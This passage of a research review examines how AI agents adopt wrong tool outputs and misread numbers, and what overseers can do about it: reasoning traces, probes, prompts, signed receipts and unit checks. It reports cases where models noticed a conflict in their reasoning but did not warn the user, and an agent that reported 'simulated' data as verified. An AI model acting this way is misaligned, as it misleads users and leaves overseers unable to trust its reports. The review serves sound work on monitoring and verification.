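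A model's reasoning can look very different from its answer. The table covers runs in which a model adopted a mildly wrong result from the code executor. The last three columns are percentages of the runs with readable reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning available | Readable in | Mentions a conflict | Mentions the right value | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | Full trace | 355 of 355 runs | 87.9 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
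| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Full trace | 173 of 173 runs | 96.0 | 64.2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Summary | 499 of 544 runs | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Summary | 368 of 439 runs | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

An overseer reading Qwen3-30B's traces would have found the right value in nearly three quarters of the runs where the user got a wrong one. For the GPT models, OpenAI releases only summaries of the traces, and these would have been little help. The models may have noticed fewer problems, or the summaries may have left them out. An overseer can't tell which without the full traces, so a summary that mentions no problem isn't evidence that the model saw none.

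The Qwen figures probably overstate how often the models noticed the error. GPT-5.6-Luna labelled the traces, and it also counted remarks about formatting and rounding as conflicts. The researchers compared its labels with people's only on search traces, where people agreed with 84% of the conflicts it reported. The figures also come only from runs where the tool returned a wrong result. If the models express doubt about correct results nearly as often, an alarm based on the traces would be useless.

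Nearly every model called the code executor more often when the executor's results were wrong. An overseer may also be able to spot errors by watching the log for extra calls, without reading any reasoning, although a hard problem might produce extra calls too.

Full records of failed tasks often contain evidence that could have prevented the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering questions with web searches and other tools. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the team gave its answer or the run ended. In 41 of these runs the agents never mentioned the evidence, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

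Claude did the labelling, and no person has yet checked a sample of it. The study also covers only failures, so it leaves out tasks where agents used such evidence to recover and succeed.

Sometimes no agent writes the final answer. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by one system and found 25 in which a content filter had stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer itself, which a user couldn't have known from the answer alone.

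### A signal inside the network

With an open-weight model, researchers can also check its internal states for signs of trouble. For each of three models, Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these states as input, to distinguish runs in which the model accepted the code executor's correct result from runs in which it adopted a corrupted one. They recorded the states just after the first result arrived, before the model wrote anything more.

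A probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen corrupted run a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. On problems not used to train them, the probes scored 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B. Correct and corrupted results evidently affected the networks differently, even though the models accepted both.

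The probes are still far from a working alarm. The researchers trained each one on labelled examples of only one kind of fault, the executor's rescaled output, and didn't test whether it would detect a stale price or a value from the wrong record. Part of the score may also come from recognising the type of problem. Gemma-4-31B adopted no mildly wrong additions or remainders, for instance, so a probe could have labelled many of those runs correct without detecting anything about the result. This can't explain a near-perfect score, though, because the probe also had to separate right logarithms from wrong ones.

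Rare faults cause a further difficulty, because even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose one return in 1,000 is wrong, and a detector flags every wrong return but also 1% of the correct ones. In 1,000 returns, it would give one true alarm and about ten false ones. A probe with an AUROC of 0.993 could perform like this.

Yang and colleagues also tried to change the models' behavior by altering their states, a technique called steering. For each model, they calculated the average difference between its states after corrupted and correct results, then added this difference to the states while the model worked on 100 new problems. With Qwen3-30B, weak steering lowered adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy with corrupted results from 23% to 29%, while accuracy with correct results stayed at 100%. Steering four times as strong cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy fell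 to 2% with corrupted results and 10% with correct ones.

Steering didn't help the other two models much. For Gemma-4-31B, the gentle push lowered adoption by only three points and cut accuracy with corrupted results from 17% to 7%. A push twice as strong in the opposite direction raised accuracy to 36%. If the difference simply represented distrust of the tool, that push should have lowered accuracy.

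### Instructions, labels and further training

A developer without access to the network can still change the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested three added instructions on six models. The first told the model to compare returns with its own knowledge, the second to run a different check if a return conflicted with what it knew, and the third to disclose any conflict to the user. Each cell gives accuracy with correct returns, then the adoption rate with corrupted ones, both in per cent.

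| Tool | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Summaries from another model | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code executor | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

The instruction to verify looks like the best default, because with it the models adopted fewer wrong results from each of the three tools, and it didn't lower accuracy when the results were correct. Its main drawback is the extra tool calls. Even with the instruction, the models adopted 70% of the wrong search results, perhaps because it applies only once a model has noticed a conflict.

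The averages hide large differences between models. With the code executor, the instruction to verify lowered GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, but GPT-5.4-mini's only from 48.8% to 41.3%. The instruction to compare had a larger effect on GPT-5.4-mini, lowering its rate to 23.7% and GPT-5.4-nano's to 53.3%. A developer would have to test the wording on the model they plan to use.

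The instruction to compare hurt Qwen3-30B most, lowering its accuracy with correct search results from 90.7% to 71.5%. The model also received the planted wrong answer in only 204 of 418 runs, versus about 378 without the instruction. It probably searched less, which would explain much of the lost accuracy. The researchers judged the instruction to disclose by how often models adopted wrong values. They did not test its main purpose, which was to get models to warn users.

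Labels on search results had a smaller effect. When the researchers labelled every wrong result "low" reliability and told the models to consider the label, the models adopted the wrong result 70.3% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% for a "high" label and 75.4% for no label. Without the instruction, the labels made no reliable difference. The researchers labelled only wrong results, so the experiment can't show how many correct ones a model would reject because of a "low" label. Using these labels in practice would also require someone to know which results are unreliable.

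Further training had mixed results. The next table uses the same pair of figures, all for web search.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 / 83.1 | 94.5 / 68.8 | 95.5 / 67.2 |
| Imitate successful runs, including some that resisted a wrong result | 90.7 / 78.6 | 85.6 / 78.6 | 91.9 / 71.6 |
| Prefer resisting to adopting, in paired examples | 91.1 / 78.4 | 93.8 / 67.4 | 95.2 / 66.1 |
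| Reward correct answers | 92.1 / 80.6 | 94.7 / 71.3 | 95.5 / 68.1 |

Imitation made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. Paired examples lowered adoption of wrong results in all three models. Adoption fell most in Qwen3-30B, by 4.7 points, but that model also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when the results were correct. Even if every avoided adoption became a right answer, this would raise overall accuracy only where more than about 27% of search results are wrong. The 1.7-point loss could be due to chance, but so could the smaller gains in the other models.

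A fourth method trained Gemma-4-12B on signals from a teacher model. The model's accuracy when given correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly. All the training sets were small (a few hundred to 1,200 examples) and came from search questions, so these experiments don't show what larger-scale training on numerical tools could achieve.

### What a signed record proves

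*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a way to give an overseer proof of what a tool returned, which none of these remedies provides. The model requests a tool call, but separate software carries it out and writes a receipt. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and selected facts such as a price. It also includes hashes of the input and output, short codes that change if the data change.

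The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. The model gets the output and the receipt's identifier, and cites that identifier when it makes a claim. A checking program then looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts. If the model invents a wallet balance without calling the wallet service, it has no valid receipt to cite.

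In the published design, the signature covers the hash of the output but not the separate fields for the number of results and the extracted facts. To be sure nobody had altered those fields, a checker would have to derive them again from the original output.

Basu tested the system in March 2026 on 1,800 simulated agent responses in four languages. He had put an error into 1,200 of them. The table gives the percentage of each kind of error that the system detected.

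| Error in the response | Detected |
|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2 |
| Claim that nothing was found when there were results | 91.3 |
| Wrong value for a returned fact | 89.1 |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6 |
| Inference presented as a returned fact | 82.3 |
| Invented source | 78.4 |

The system also flagged 4% of the correct responses. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but these six rates average 87.2%. The test contained the same number of errors of each kind, so the overall rate should equal that average. Checking took less than 15 milliseconds per response, fast enough for everyday use. However, models' own errors may be subtler than the planted ones, and receipts can miss a misleading paraphrase.

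A receipt can show that the model copied a returned number faithfully, but not that the number was right. If a faulty executor returns 300 instead of 250 for 12.5 × 20, the receipt records 300, and an answer of 300 passes. Basu says that the system can't detect wrong tool data or faulty reasoning. Responses it marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, but that rate would fall if the tools were wrong more often.

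A receipt also can't show that the model understood the number. In the invented wallet example, if an agent reported 2,500,000 units instead of 2.5, its report would match the receipt exactly. A receipt for Lobstar Wilde's balance check would also have confirmed the figure of 52 million tokens, which the agent mistook for its latest purchase.

### The right number with the wrong meaning

This gap matters because current models seldom copy a number incorrectly. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in October 2026 on 540 questions about US company filings. For each number in an answer, a program checked whether the digits and arithmetic matched the source, and whether the number referred to the right company or group, quantity, period and unit.

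The digits and arithmetic were right for 99.0% of Claude's numbers, 98.8% of GPT's and 95.2% of DeepSeek's. But 6.2% of Claude's numbers, 5.3% of GPT's and 14.9% of DeepSeek's passed that check and still had the wrong meaning. These made up 68 to 82% of all the numbers that failed any check, or 54 to 72% without the ones that were calculated correctly but from the wrong inputs or with the wrong formula.

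A check that only looks for an answer's digits in the source would accept both of the following errors. One question asked how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in the filings but was the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. In another case, Claude read a column printed in dollars as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into $0.54 million.

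Questions about group totals were the hardest, and fewer than half of the numbers in each model's answers to them had the right meaning. Misreading may not explain all of these failures, because the agents could retrieve only a limited amount of text and may never have seen some of the other firms' filings. The scoring program also makes mistakes. A financial analyst's review suggested that about a fifth of the numbers it failed for wrong meaning were correct, and about 5% of those it passed were wrong.

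*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a proposal from the World Bank, would check units as well as digits. The model has to tag each number with the identifier of a record, such as the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, which was 5.7%. The program that displays the answer converts the model's number to the record's unit and marks it "verified" if the two match, under a rule that may require an exact match or allow rounding. A number without a tag gets no mark, so the model can't produce one just by writing "verified".

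Solatorio gives no detection rates. The comparison leaves out the sentence around the number, so a model could tag 256 with the record for one Point72 firm, call it the group's total, and still get the mark. A careful reader might notice the error, because the display lets users see details of the record. As written, the rule for abbreviations can also accept a number that is a thousand times too small, unless the program checks that the text includes "thousand" or "K".

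### Checks outside the model

Ordinary software and people can check other parts of the process. The table compares five such checks.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the figure with a separate program | Arithmetic slips and faulty executors | Wrong inputs or the wrong formula | Proposed |
| Store each number with its unit and scale | Missing or repeated conversions, mixed currencies | A value from the wrong record in the same unit | Used in the dark matter pipeline |
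| Reject values outside a set range | Very large errors and impossible signs | Believable errors | Used in the dark matter pipeline |
| Compare with a second source | A stale or faulty tool | Errors that both sources share | Proposed |
| Ask a person to approve actions above a set amount | Large mistaken payments | Small errors, and large ones that look normal | Proposed |

Recomputing works only if the second program doesn't depend on the first. Rerunning the code on Yang and colleagues' corrupted executor would only have repeated the error. Basu suggests replaying calculations when an agent has worked outside the receipt system, but gives no detection rate.

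Typed units are the most direct fix for the wallet problem. The software would store the balance as 2,500,000 with a scale of six decimal places, convert it once, and block any attempt to multiply the raw amount by a price. Each price could carry a timestamp, so a program could pick the latest one and the model wouldn't have to guess the order. Someone would have to know the rules and enter them correctly. In the filings Zhu and colleagues used, investment managers stated values in thousands of dollars before 3 January 2023 and in dollars afterwards, and the rows the agents received didn't include the unit.

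Range limits are useful alongside units because they can catch an error without identifying its cause. In the wallet example, an upper limit of $10,000 on the holding would catch the unread decimals but not the reversed prices. Tighter limits catch more errors but also block more correct values, especially in a market where prices can double in a day.

A second source could expose a wrong return that the model cannot detect on its own. The two sources may differ slightly even when neither is wrong, so the developer has to decide how large a gap should stop the agent. If the sources are two price services that copy the same exchange, their agreement is little evidence that the price is right. And if the agent misunderstands the format, it may misread both returns in the same way.

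Human approval limits the damage from errors that other checks miss, but only if a program outside the agent calculates the amount. If Lobstar Wilde had supplied its own estimate of about $300, a $1,000 approval limit wouldn't have stopped the transfer. A program that multiplied the number of tokens by the market price would have put the amount in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The person approving a payment also needs to see the tool's original return and the conversion, since a request with only the agent's conclusion would repeat its mistake.

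None of these five checks works well for anchoring, because a forecast has no correct value to look up. A developer can run the forecast again without the earlier number and compare the two forecasts. The five checks are better suited to catching ignored data. If a price service returned $1.90 and the agent used $1.00 from memory, a receipt or a recomputation from the returned price would expose the difference.

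For a rough comparison of broader controls, Wang and colleagues had the labelling model judge which ones would have detected the problem and been able to act on it in each of their 95 failures. By its judgment, an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored would have done both in 74% of the runs. Checking beliefs against the actual state of files, websites or other systems would have done so in 43%, requiring a source for every stored fact in 38%, and human review in 33%. The model based these judgments on the records, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place, so the percentages aren't detection rates.

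### Fifty readings in a row

A small error rate becomes serious when a task needs many readings. If an agent reads each number correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then

probability that all *n* readings are right = *p*ⁿ

An agent that reads each number with 99% accuracy will get ten readings all correct 90% of the time, but fifty only 61% of the time. After 69 readings, at least one error is more likely than not. To get all fifty correct 90% of the time, the agent would need an accuracy of about 99.8% on each.

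Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, then show why real models depart from it. They gave models a list of words with a whole number beside each. On every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have been free of errors after 15 turns.

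The researchers then replaced the models' earlier totals with wrong ones. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were on turn 100, even though the score for each turn counted only whether the model added the new number correctly. Errors in the history evidently made further errors more likely. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. Sinha and colleagues also found that GPT-5 could add more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, so Qwen3-32B's decline shouldn't be taken as typical of current reasoning models.

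A wrong number can still do harm long after a model has read it. If a balance is wrong, for example, every step that uses it can be carried out correctly and still give a wrong result. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and its effect became visible only much later.

Errors can also depend on each other because they share a cause. Suppose an agent always misreads the scale of one unusual coin and reads everything else correctly. If 1% of tasks involve only that coin and the rest don't involve it, 99% of all readings are still right. But all fifty readings are right in 99% of tasks and wrong in the other 1%. A flawless task is therefore much more likely than the formula predicts, but a task with any errors has far more of them.

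Repeating a reading is a better check when the two readings fail independently. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 cases. If their errors come from the same misunderstanding, both will be wrong once in 100 cases, and asking the model again adds nothing. A conversion program written from the service's documentation is a better second check because it's less likely to fail for the same reason as the model.
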